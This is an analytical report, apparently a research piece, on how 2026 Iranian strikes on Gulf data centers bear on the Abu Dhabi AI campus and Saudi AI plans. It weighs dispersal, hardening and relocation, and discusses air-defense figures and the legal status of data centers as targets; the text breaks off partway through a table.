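The size of the campus adds to the danger. Stan says the reason for building a network of smaller sites is to avoid creating a target that nobody could miss. A site of 26 square kilometers is impossible to hide, and an attack on it would make news around the world because it is the largest AI project outside the United States. An attack on one of a dozen ordinary buildings would do less damage and bring Iran less attention.

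Dispersal limits how much computing a single strike can stop. For example, if the first gigawatt stays where it is and the UAE spreads the other 4 GW over eight 500 MW sites, each with its own power supply, disabling one new site would stop 10% of the computing and disabling the first phase would stop 20%. To stop half of the total, Iran would have to disable at least four sites (the first phase and three new ones). On a single campus, damage to a shared power station or grid connection could in the worst case stop everything at once. The actual losses would depend on how the designers arrange the power supply, and on whether Iran could hit many sites in one wave, as it hit two AWS facilities in the UAE within a day.

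The partners can no longer take the Gulf's safety for granted. Daniel Benaim, the former American diplomat, told Reuters that changes to harden critical infrastructure were "vitally necessary". He expects every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure foreign partners and investors. Atalan thinks the largest AI campuses will no longer automatically be the most attractive, and that the advantage will go to those that companies can trust and insure.

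Reassuring customers matters most for the 4 GW that may move, because that capacity had no named users in 2025. A company that has not chosen a location can ask for a protected building before it signs. Deciding now could also spare the UAE from rebuilding finished data centers after another strike.

Independent experts support protecting data centers more clearly than spreading them across the UAE. Benaim spoke of hardening, but in the remarks Reuters published he did not say that the UAE should break up the campus. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, said that companies would need to harden future facilities, possibly underground, or build outside the country, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. Atalan wants Gulf governments to treat AI campuses, their power systems and their cables as critical infrastructure, like ports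 and airports, with common security standards and emergency plans. He looks for backup mostly outside the UAE, in neighboring Gulf states and in countries such as India and the United States.

All three would therefore probably welcome the concrete, the interceptors and the spare cooling. Dispersal within the UAE has less support from named experts. It would move most of the computing away from the air base and reduce what Iran could destroy in a single strike, but every new site would still be within range of Iranian missiles.

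## The case for building on in the Gulf

Most other planned sites for AI data centers in the Gulf are also within range of Iranian missiles, but the region's governments want to keep building there. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute (DW spells his name Suleiman) defended that choice most fully on May 22, 2026, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. He argues that Iran hit Amazon's data centers in March to make companies and investors hesitate, and that it failed.

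Iran has not publicly stated that aim. The IRGC spoke of retaliation and the data centers' military value. Soliman infers the motive from the targets, which is plausible because AI is central to the Gulf states' plans for their economies after oil. But nobody outside Tehran knows how much hesitation Iran would have considered a success, so it is hard to judge whether Iran failed.

Gulf officials told Soliman that their AI projects were a top national priority and that they would not suspend them because of the war. He also quotes the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, who told a conference in early May that his country was not hedging on American technology but "doubling down". Otaiba was promising Washington that the UAE would stay with American suppliers, which leaves open how much the country will build and where.

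### Capital, energy and geography

Soliman argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's three main advantages. The first is capital. He puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion and says that no other class of investor is paying such sums, though large American technology companies also build at this scale. But sovereign wealth funds can wait decades for a return, without the quarterly pressure that listed companies face from shareholders. The state provides the capital for many Gulf projects, so an American partner has less to lose if a missile hits the building.

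He adds that states often invest more in a strategic industry when it comes under threat. Ukraine expanded its defense technology under Russian bombardment. South Korea began a state-led industrial drive after President Nixon signaled in 1969 that some American troops would leave. Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion.

These examples are better evidence about governments than about customers. Ukraine's army buys drones because of the war, and buyers of the most advanced chips have had few alternatives to Taiwan. But companies can rent AI computing in many countries, so the Gulf states could be as determined as Taiwan and still struggle to find tenants.

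Energy is the advantage most exposed to the war. The Gulf still has abundant oil, gas and sunshine, but a data center needs working power plants. Soliman warned that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would almost certainly strike energy facilities in the Gulf in return. The IRGC said the United States struck the Darkhovin nuclear plant in July. If so, part of that scenario may already have happened.

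The case for the Gulf's location rests on latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. Soliman puts the round trip between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. These figures are consistent with the speed of light in glass fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. At that speed, a round trip between the Gulf and Mumbai, 2,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 20 milliseconds. From Virginia, 13,000 kilometers from Mumbai, it takes at least 130. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add the rest.

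An extra seventh of a second of delay matters little for training, which can run almost anywhere, and a user would barely notice it when a chatbot takes several seconds to write its answer. It is more of a problem in a spoken conversation, or when software sends hundreds of requests one after another.

Soliman wants governments to avoid putting gigawatts of capacity in one cluster, and to build in hardening and spare power and cooling from the start. He does not defend the original plan for Abu Dhabi. More than three months later, Reuters reported that the UAE was considering changes much like those he proposed. Soliman is one of the few named experts who clearly support dispersal, although he doesn't say whether all the sites should be in one country.

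He also thinks the region can defend its data centers. By his figures, Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war up to May 6, and about 95% of them caused no impact. That still leaves 403 impacts, and two direct hits in March were enough to cripple AWS's UAE region.

During the ceasefire, Soliman expected investment to rebound after the war, and to do so faster the sooner the fighting ended. The ceasefire has since collapsed, and missiles have hit two more data centers in Bahrain. The Gulf may have kept its advantages, but neither side has agreed to the peace that his forecast depends on.

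### Did investors overreact?

Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) made a similar case on March 19, less than three weeks after the first strikes. The research firm DC Byte counted 233 data centers in the Gulf. Only a handful had suffered from the conflict, and operators had rerouted the major workloads. Amazon's shares had risen since the attacks, and analysts suggested that its customers would now pay to store data in more places.

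The small number of buildings hit understates the damage, because they included important sites of AWS, the world's largest cloud company. After the article was published, AWS also lost its second zone in Bahrain and gave up on restoring some customers' data, which gave investors more reason to worry.

Semafor's evidence also gives only limited support to building in the Gulf itself. Investors expected Europe to gain as businesses spread their data, and Semafor suggested that the UAE might have to look abroad for sites. G42 already had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, and it planned data centers in France, Italy and Kazakhstan. An Emirati AI company could therefore benefit from the war even if the Abu Dhabi campus stayed small.

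### Progress on the first phase

Work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued during the war, which is the strongest evidence for the Gulf's commitment. Khazna still promised the first 200 MW for the fourth quarter and said it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, according to a Bloomberg report that The Washington Post carried on September 4.

That was about three months later than Mubadala's chief executive had promised in December 2025. By June 5, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* gave the end of the year as the date. The delay is small for a project of this size, especially when the war was holding up hardware deliveries.

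Nobody seems to have announced by early December that any of the 200 MW was running. Epoch AI still listed nothing in operation on November 23. It projected that the first two buildings would be working by December 1, based on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman, but they were going up faster. The Ajman project was more than a year late, with completion due in December 2026.

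Epoch AI's projection therefore shows only what was likely. The companies could have switched on some of the servers without announcing it. But Epoch AI estimates that the 200 MW cost $7.6 billion, and after months of questions about the war, the partners would have had good reason to publicize a successful start. Khazna had until the end of December to meet its date.

The rest of the first gigawatt needs eight more buildings of 100 MW each, and satellite images from November 2025 showed no clear sign of them. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, and G42 promised it by about October 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a building takes about a year and a half to build, so G42 could start all eight as late as April 2027 and still keep its promise, if it can build them at the same time.

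The first phase of the campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate, just as OpenAI has dropped the brand from newer projects elsewhere.

### "On track" and "being revised"

A week after the report of Khazna's progress, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan for the campus. Both reports can be accurate because Khazna was describing the first 200 MW, or 4% of the planned 5 GW, while the revision mostly concerns the 4 GW that nobody seems to have started building.

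If G42 has not started the buildings for the other 800 MW of the first phase, it could still add the protection against air attack that sources described to Reuters. The two nearly finished buildings would be harder to change.

The continued construction is limited evidence that the UAE is willing to build on at the original scale. By the time the war began, the partners had already put up much of the first two buildings, and abandoning them would have wasted the money spent on them. Finishing them is a much easier decision than starting another 4 GW under the threat of missiles. A new building contract for the later phases, signed after the July strikes, would be much better evidence.

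### Saudi Arabia's plan

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has a plan even larger than Abu Dhabi's and has become more ambitious during the war. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain wants 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and that the company says the war has not delayed it. Two months later, its 2030 target had risen to 3 GW, according to *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026).

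Humain's funding is much smaller than its ambitions. People familiar with the matter said in September that it planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, the money would help pay for 250 MW of data centers that Humain is building with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems, which the partners might eventually expand to 1 GW. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. The oil company Aramco also took a 49% stake in Humain, in a deal that included about $2.6 billion in contributions for future investment.

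These sums total about $5.8 billion, part of which Humain still has to raise. At the first phase's price in Abu Dhabi, 6 GW would cost about $180 billion, so Humain has lined up about 3% of the total. It will need to raise far more, even though developers often borrow much more than their investors put in and some customers may pay for their own chips.

The November loans show how much larger its future projects are than its present ones. The smaller loan, $293 million, buys chips for only about 25 MW. The larger, $373 million, pays for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post.

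By September 1, Humain and a partner, DataVolt, were building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, but Iranian missiles that can reach Israel can also reach Oxagon.

Other Saudi projects are at an earlier stage. In October Humain was seeking a builder for a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, a contract worth about $1 billion with an option to double the capacity, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain had earlier planned to open sites of about 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam by mid-2026, according to a table of Gulf projects by the events company Informa Connect (2026). The October tender may be for a different site, but if it is for the same one, Humain was seeking a builder months after the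 planned opening.

MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that in September Humain chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus. The contractor joined through early contractor involvement, in which a builder helps with planning and design before main construction begins. The choice is a real step, but it does not commit Humain to building 6 GW.

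If Humain builds that campus, Saudi Arabia will have more computing in one place than the UAE planned for Abu Dhabi, while the UAE spreads its data centers out. Saudi Arabia is still exposed to the war, as the Houthi strike on a Riyadh office tower in December showed.

Humain has at least found some demand. In October it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That deal came three months after the missile strikes in Bahrain, so the customer knew about the danger.

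### How patient is Gulf money?

Soliman's case depends heavily on governments continuing to pay through a crisis. Local investors seem willing to keep investing. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, told Bloomberg that the war had not deterred these investors. In July the Abu Dhabi fund MGX raised $49 billion, one of the largest sums ever for a fund devoted to AI deals.

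However, MGX can spend that money anywhere, and Gulf state funds already own stakes in American AI companies. The size of the fund is good evidence that Abu Dhabi still believes in AI as an investment, but much weaker evidence that Abu Dhabi is a good place to build data centers.

The Dubai property company DAMAC is also diversifying. Its chairman, Hussain Sajwani, has chosen sites in 13 countries for data centers with a total capacity of 6 GW, at a cost of about $66 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *'The Donald of Dubai'* (2026). The total capacity is similar to Humain's, but the sites are in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, so not all of the 6 GW is part of the Gulf's buildout.

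Saudi Arabia wants to spend less state money. Its Public Investment Fund, which founded Humain, has told its companies to rely on it less, and Humain hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr. of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a 2029 listing would come during construction, before most of the spending. Humain would then depend partly on the kind of shareholders Soliman considers less patient than governments.

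G42 is also looking for outside money, so the Gulf's largest AI companies are no longer relying on their own governments alone. Its executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Soliman, who is also director of AI and compute infrastructure at the consulting firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that this might have more to do with chips than with cash. American rules allow G42 to buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, and an American owner could help it keep that access, though G42 may also want the money.

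### Smaller projects in Qatar and Oman

Other Gulf states have kept announcing projects. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead, according to Soliman. Qatar is inside the Gulf and close to Iran, so it shares most of the UAE's exposure.

Oman is better placed for deliveries because ships can reach its main coast without passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Developers plan a 45 MW campus at Khazaen Economic City, west of Muscat (Prabhu, 2026, *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen*), and the British company Yamna plans a $1.3 billion AI data center in Salalah, on the Arabian Sea. Neither project comes close to replacing one of the large campuses.

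### Announced and built capacity

On October 23, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) found that the region had the land, power and capital for data centers, but that its project pipeline was "still almost entirely at the design stage". This is the main objection to the case for building on, because a government can easily promise to continue with projects when it has yet to pay for most of them.

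The capacity figures support MEED:

| | Announced | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW (May 2025) | 200 MW visible (November 2025) | None reported (early December 2026) |
| Humain | More than 6 GW by 2034 (September 2026) | At least 100 MW (September 2026) | Unclear |
| All Gulf states, all data centers | 3.5 to 10 GW, depending on the count (2026) | Unclear; 2 GW "under development" (March 2026) | 0.9 GW (2025) to about 1 GW (August 2026) |

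Construction is visible or reported for about 300 MW of the 11 GW in the two largest plans, or roughly 3%. The real share may be higher because the Abu Dhabi images are a year old. In May 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced that the partners were breaking ground on a full gigawatt, but six months later the images clearly showed only two of the ten buildings it would need.

Estimates of planned data center capacity across the Gulf vary widely. The credit insurer Allianz Trade puts it at more than 3.5 GW in its *GCC Semiconductors Report 2026*, while Soliman counts 8 to 10 GW in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar alone. The market research firm Arizton estimates in *GCC Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio* that upcoming capacity is about 6.6 times existing capacity. Roughly 1 GW operates today, so that ratio would mean about 6.6 GW still to come. Arizton also estimates that Saudi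 Arabia accounts for about 67% of the upcoming capacity.

These firms probably disagree about when to count an announcement as a project. Abu Dhabi and Humain together have announced at least 11 GW, more than any of the regional totals, so the lower counts must leave out much of what the two have promised. DC Byte's 2 GW "under development" may also include projects still being designed, so it doesn't contradict MEED.

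Estimates of existing capacity vary less. Allianz Trade gives about 900 MW for 2025, and Marmore MENA's *Is the GCC the Next Global AI Data Centre Hub?* (2026) gives roughly 1 GW for August 2026. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Most of these data centers are ordinary ones that store files and run business software. The Gulf has shown that it can build data centers quickly, but not yet at the size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

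Both Allianz Trade and Marmore MENA expect the Gulf to have about 3 GW or more of data center capacity by 2030, triple today's level. But Humain's new 2030 target alone would account for all 3 GW, leaving no room for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi or the data centers that already exist. Unless capacity grows well beyond 3 GW, some of the announced projects will have to open later or shrink.

Government money makes it more likely that Gulf data centers will be built despite the war. MEED's *The GCC Data Centre Projects Market 2026* (2026) tracks more than 174 active and planned projects worth over $93 billion. According to Marmore MENA, sovereign funds allow such projects to complete their financing before they have tenants, whereas private developers elsewhere have to sign tenants first. Financing projects this way also removes an early test of demand. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches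 at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

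## The case for putting the computing elsewhere

Splitting up the Abu Dhabi campus would still leave all 5 GW within range of Iranian missiles. Several analysts in Washington think companies should build the largest AI data centers in the United States or in allied countries farther from Iran, and only smaller ones in the Gulf.

### American dependence on the Gulf

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued this before the war. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), published a week before the campus was unveiled, compared computing to oil. It argued that the United States had struggled for half a century to stop depending on Middle Eastern oil, and that moving its most advanced AI systems to the Gulf would create a new dependence.

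They worried mainly about the Gulf states' ties to China, their spying on American citizens, and the risk that American technology would leak to rivals. The article did not mention missiles. But Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Winter-Levy had also warned about drones before the war, in a Washington Post article written with Chris Chivvis.

The March strikes on AWS gave the argument its most concrete example. In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) noted that the United States had spent heavily to bring chip production home from a geopolitical hotspot, and argued that it made no sense to move the next critical technology to another "danger zone".

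Winter-Levy accepts that American companies will build some data centers in the Gulf. In a television interview in March, he called some building there inevitable and said that only the biggest and most critical clusters should be in the United States or close allies. In a 2025 article, he and Phillips-Robins proposed that American companies could build some data centers with partners such as G42, but not their largest and most sophisticated ones, and that Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

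The Abu Dhabi campus fits Winter-Levy's limits fairly well, apart from its size, if it mostly runs already trained models for users in the region, as its partners suggested in 2025. It would not fit them if it were a multi-gigawatt cluster for training OpenAI's best models.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centers worldwide will draw more than 100 GW by 2030, so the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would be at most about 5% of the total. But they think losing even a single-digit share of the world's computing could do real harm. They were discussing governments that might withhold computing as oil exporters have withheld oil, though a missile attack could have the same effect.

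### The financial case for the Gulf

In the March interview, Winter-Levy expected the war to raise insurance premiums and make engineers harder to recruit. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) who would insure a $20 billion data center in the Middle East. Constellation sells electricity in the United States, so it stands to gain if data centers go there instead.

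Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model of a 100 MW data center in ten countries to estimate the war's effect. Before the war, a data center in the UAE had the highest estimated lifetime value, about 3.5% more than one in the United States. The UAE's main advantage was speed, with a project taking about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. Cost was a smaller advantage. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* provisionally estimates that a 100 MW data center costs about the same in total in both countries.

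The model includes two war scenarios:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of the investment | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE's value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi slipped by only about three months, less than in either scenario, but that work was well advanced before the war. A project that starts now could face longer delays. A private company that has a choice of countries could well build elsewhere over a gap of a few percent, but a government that wants the industry for its own sake is unlikely to.

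### The "loyalty test"

In *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026), Muhammad Saad blames American policy for making the data centers targets, arguing that Washington first made AI a "loyalty test". To get American chips, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment and give up their Chinese technology investments. G42 later became one of only two non-American companies on a target list from Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

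Saad argues that Washington then used the same commercial technology in the war. The US military reportedly used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Claude runs on AWS's cloud, which also serves Gulf banks and government services. In Saad's view, Iran concluded from this that the data centers were legitimate targets.

The UAE might have come under attack even if it had not sided with Washington over China. Iran also struck airports, ports and oil facilities in the Gulf, which had nothing to do with the AI deals. A campus with Chinese chips might have been safer from a deliberate strike, but it would still have been next to an air base with American troops.

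The evidence of military use is weaker. AWS has data centers around the world, and nobody has publicly shown that military work ran in the ones Iran hit. The Intercept (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the sites had military uses. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorizes an exception. The analysis reports no known exception for the Gulf.

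Iran still had some reason to be suspicious. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a large cloud contract with the US Department of Defense. Oracle is due to operate the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus with OpenAI, so Iran could suspect it too, whatever work is done there.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a building is either a civilian object or a military objective. According to Just Security, a military objective must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" at the time. The definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but it binds them as customary law.

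An Amazon data center is a lawful target only if the armed forces are using that particular building or plan to use it. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian. Iranian state television said that the IRGC attacked the sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military, but the law requires an attacker to determine that role before attacking.

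Suppose a data center has ten halls, nine for banks and hospitals and one for an army's targeting software. The army's use makes the whole building a military objective, but an attacker still must not strike it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the other nine halls as civilian harm, because an attacker cannot destroy one hall and spare the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it.

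Lost services count mainly when they lead to physical harm. If the attacker could foresee that hospital patients would die because their records disappeared, those deaths would count under both views. Losing access to a bank account would not, unless it led to physical harm such as severe hunger.

If the AWS sites had no military use or planned use, the strikes were unlawful. Just Security did not reach a final judgment because too little information was public. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called Iran's attacks on data centers likely war crimes. It had too little information to say the same of American and Israeli strikes on Tehran, but wrote that they also risked being indiscriminate and unlawful. By August, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent.

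Governments also have to protect their own civilians by separating military from civilian computing where they can. South Korea, for example, built a dedicated data center for its defense documents. Saad's argument therefore supports having Washington and Abu Dhabi keep military work out of the campus, which is a smaller change than moving it abroad. That would strengthen the campus's legal protection, but Iran could not easily check that no military work was done there and might not believe it.

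### The hope of American protection

Before the war, some Gulf leaders hoped that AI would make them safer, reasoning that the United States would have to defend the Gulf if companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depended on it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". It described the idea as untested.

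Iran attacked a few weeks later. In July, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argued that the deals had not bound the United States to defend the Gulf, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh were instead dealing with the damage from an American-led "war of choice". *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said Gulf governments had begun to wonder whether siding with Washington had caused the threat.

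The AI deals did not keep the Gulf out of the war, and it is unclear whether they would have protected it if they had been further along. None of the Abu Dhabi campus was running when the war began, so the United States would have lost little computing capacity if Iran had destroyed it. Washington might do more to defend several gigawatts that OpenAI and the American government relied on, but American companies would have to put that much capacity at risk to find out.

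On July 14, during the war, the Commerce Department published a rule that lifted most restrictions on chip exports to the UAE and put the country in the same category as long-standing American allies. An article in Just Security interprets the rule partly as a reward for supporting the United States against Iran, and criticizes it for encouraging construction on a "geopolitical fault line". Two people worked on both the article and the Carnegie model, so the two sources are not fully independent.

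The rule also makes it easier to build elsewhere, because G42 can now buy advanced chips for data centers abroad as well as in the UAE.

### G42's computing abroad

G42 had computing abroad long before the war. In October 2024, a G42 executive said the company had 21 exaflops of computing capacity in the United States and 5 in the UAE (Semafor, *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE*, 2024). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Most of the American capacity was in Condor Galaxy, a network of supercomputers that G42 was building with the California chipmaker Cerebras.

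That ratio is now out of date or soon will be. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi should provide the equivalent of about 253,000 H100 chips. An H100 does roughly a million billion calculations per second in typical AI work, so the total would be about 250 exaflops, twelve times what G42 had in the United States in 2024.

G42 has expanded its American sites since then, but on a much smaller scale. G42's *Core42 advances U.S. AI infrastructure strategy with expanded New York deployment* announced that a site near Buffalo would grow from 18 to 60 MW. The company also has computing capacity in Texas, California and Minnesota. Replacing the 4 GW that may leave the Abu Dhabi campus would take about 67 sites the size of the expanded one near Buffalo.

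In other countries, many of G42's projects are still plans:

- In France, it had installed computing equipment in Grenoble by October 2025 and planned to open an AI cloud within months, according to Aletihad (2025). It was also preparing projects in Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Indonesia.
- In Vietnam, G42 and local partners promised three data centers, with commitments of up to $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 Leads $1 Billion Data Center Project in Vietnam* (2026).
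- In Greece, G42 signed initial agreements in October 2026 to explore building AI infrastructure, as reported by Nagraj (2026), in *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*.

Only the Greek agreements came after the war began. G42 has wanted to expand abroad for years, so these projects do not show that it is giving up on Abu Dhabi.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, is backing a French-Emirati data center venture worth more than $30 billion, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The venture is the UAE's largest known project in Europe, and its value is about the price of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

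Data centers planned abroad, far from Iranian missiles, can also fail to open. In May 2026, the partners in a planned $1 billion data center in Kenya canceled it, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026). It was probably the geothermal-powered project that G42 and Microsoft had announced two years earlier. DW does not give a reason, so the cancellation may have had nothing to do with the war.

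### Power and local opposition elsewhere

Investors quickly became interested in European data centers. In March, a private equity manager told Semafor there was "even more action than we expected." Some Gulf-based customers had also started sending work to data centers in India, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute.

But Europe would have to build far more than it has so far. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all its major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than a single cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Construction is also slower in most of the countries they studied. They estimate that going from approval to first operation takes 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, mostly because of crowded grids and slow permits.

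In the Carnegie model, electricity prices matter less than speed, but Britain may be an exception. OpenAI paused its Stargate project there because industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States, The Next Web reported. In the model, doubling the price of electricity adds $441 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW American data center. Paying four times the American price would therefore add about $1.3 billion, which is more than a two-year delay would cost.

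The United States has cheaper power but is running short of it. Large transformers, which connect big sites to the grid, take more than two years on average to arrive. Polls show data centers are unpopular, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new ones. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought easier permits would solve much of the problem, and that companies could otherwise build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. A year later, they and Tawil concluded that the United States could not build enough on its own and wanted to include the Gulf in a wider network of partners.

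Such a network would suit training better than services that must respond quickly to users in South Asia. India is even closer than Abu Dhabi to many of those users, but building there can be slow. The company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW data center.

### What the UAE would give up

Winter-Levy's argument is about American security, but the UAE has its own interests. A government can tax and inspect data centers on its territory, require them to work with local companies and insist that sensitive data stay in the country. If G42 builds in Texas or France instead, it may earn the same income, but another government gets those powers. In a crisis, that government could also limit the UAE's access to the computing.

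A campus in Abu Dhabi would give the UAE only part of this control, because American companies would still supply the chips and most of the models. Without updates from those companies, the models would fall behind. The UAE would probably lose least by moving commercial training abroad and most by moving the systems its government relies on, which need far less than 5 GW.

In 2025 the UAE promised to match its data centers at home with equally large ones in the United States, which already puts some of its investment out of Iran's range. This obligation shrinks if the UAE builds less at home, so a smaller campus would not automatically mean more Emirati computing in America.

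### Would leaving reward Iran?

In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (July 2026), Soliman, who made the case for continuing to build in the Gulf, says the calls to relocate rest on the beliefs that the Gulf is too unstable for critical infrastructure and that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. He rejects the second belief outright.

Another objection is that moving the data centers would give Iran what it wanted if, as he believes, it attacked them to scare off investors. Iran might then try the same with airports, ports and oil facilities, most of which the Gulf states cannot move.

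The objection is weaker if Iran mainly wanted revenge or thought it was hitting military computers. Even if Soliman is right about the motive, the Gulf states would get most of the benefit of standing firm, while the companies that stay would bear much of the risk. An American company has little reason to accept that risk unless Gulf governments pay for protection and cover losses.

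## Would smaller, protected sites survive another attack?

Splitting up the campus makes sense only if more of the computing would survive an attack. That depends on how many weapons get past the UAE's air defenses and how much computing each one disables.

### What got past the air defenses

Iran launched more than 1,000 weapons at the UAE in the first four days of the war, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). By March 2, the UAE had detected 689 drones and intercepted 645 of them, according to Emirati defense ministry figures reported by the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. The other 44, about 6%, came down in the country.

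| Period in 2026 | Drones detected | Intercepted | Came down | Share that came down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 209 | 195 | 14 (some at sea) | 6.7% |
| February 28 to March 2 | 689 | 645 | 44 | 6.4% |
| March 7 only | 121 | 119 | 2 | 1.7% |
| March 10 only | 35 | 26 | 9 | 26% |
| February 28 to March 10 | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 6.1% |

The overall share that got through stayed close to 6%, but it varied widely from day to day. March 7 was one of the best days for the defenses, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 15 ballistic missiles, 119 drones on Saturday* (2026). Three days later, a quarter of a much smaller attack got through.

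The UAE did far better against ballistic missiles. By March 10 it had detected 262 and destroyed 241 of them, while 19 fell into the sea and only two struck the country, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026).

The ministry then stopped publishing the number that got through. Its running total on March 11 was 1,514 drones "intercepted", Aletihad reported. That equals the 1,475 it had detected by March 10 plus the 39 from March 11, so the new total seems to include the 90 drones that had come down. The same is probably true of the totals for May 10 (551 ballistic missiles, 2,265 drones and 29 cruise missiles). These totals show how heavy the attacks were, but not how many weapons got through after March 10.

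All these numbers come from a government at war, which wants its defenses to look strong. The defense publisher Janes (2026) attributes them to the ministry without vouching for them. They are also hard for outsiders to check, because the UAE has arrested more than 60 people over footage of the attacks. Still, the ministry reported bad days as well as good ones, which makes its numbers somewhat more credible.

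Even if the figures are right, 6% is not the chance that a drone hits its target. Some of the 90 drones probably landed in empty desert, which would make the chance lower. On the other hand, the ministry's count leaves out any drones it did not detect.

Debris from intercepted weapons also did damage. On the first day, it hit some civilian facilities, according to the official statement carried by the radio station Hit 96.7. In April, debris caused fires at a petrochemicals plant in Abu Dhabi and damaged gas facilities.

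### One large site or five smaller ones

If Iran aimed 100 drones at the UAE's AI computing and 6% got through, an average of six would arrive, whether the UAE had one 5 GW site or five 1 GW sites. Spreading the computing across sites can reduce how much of it each hit stops, but it doesn't reduce the number of hits.

The table below works this out for three kinds of site, as an illustration and not a forecast. It assumes that Iran divides the drones evenly among the sites, that every drone has the same 6% chance, and that the 5 GW consist of fifty 100 MW buildings like those in the first phase.

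| Effect of the hits | Average loss, one 5 GW site | Average loss, five 1 GW sites |
|---|---|---|
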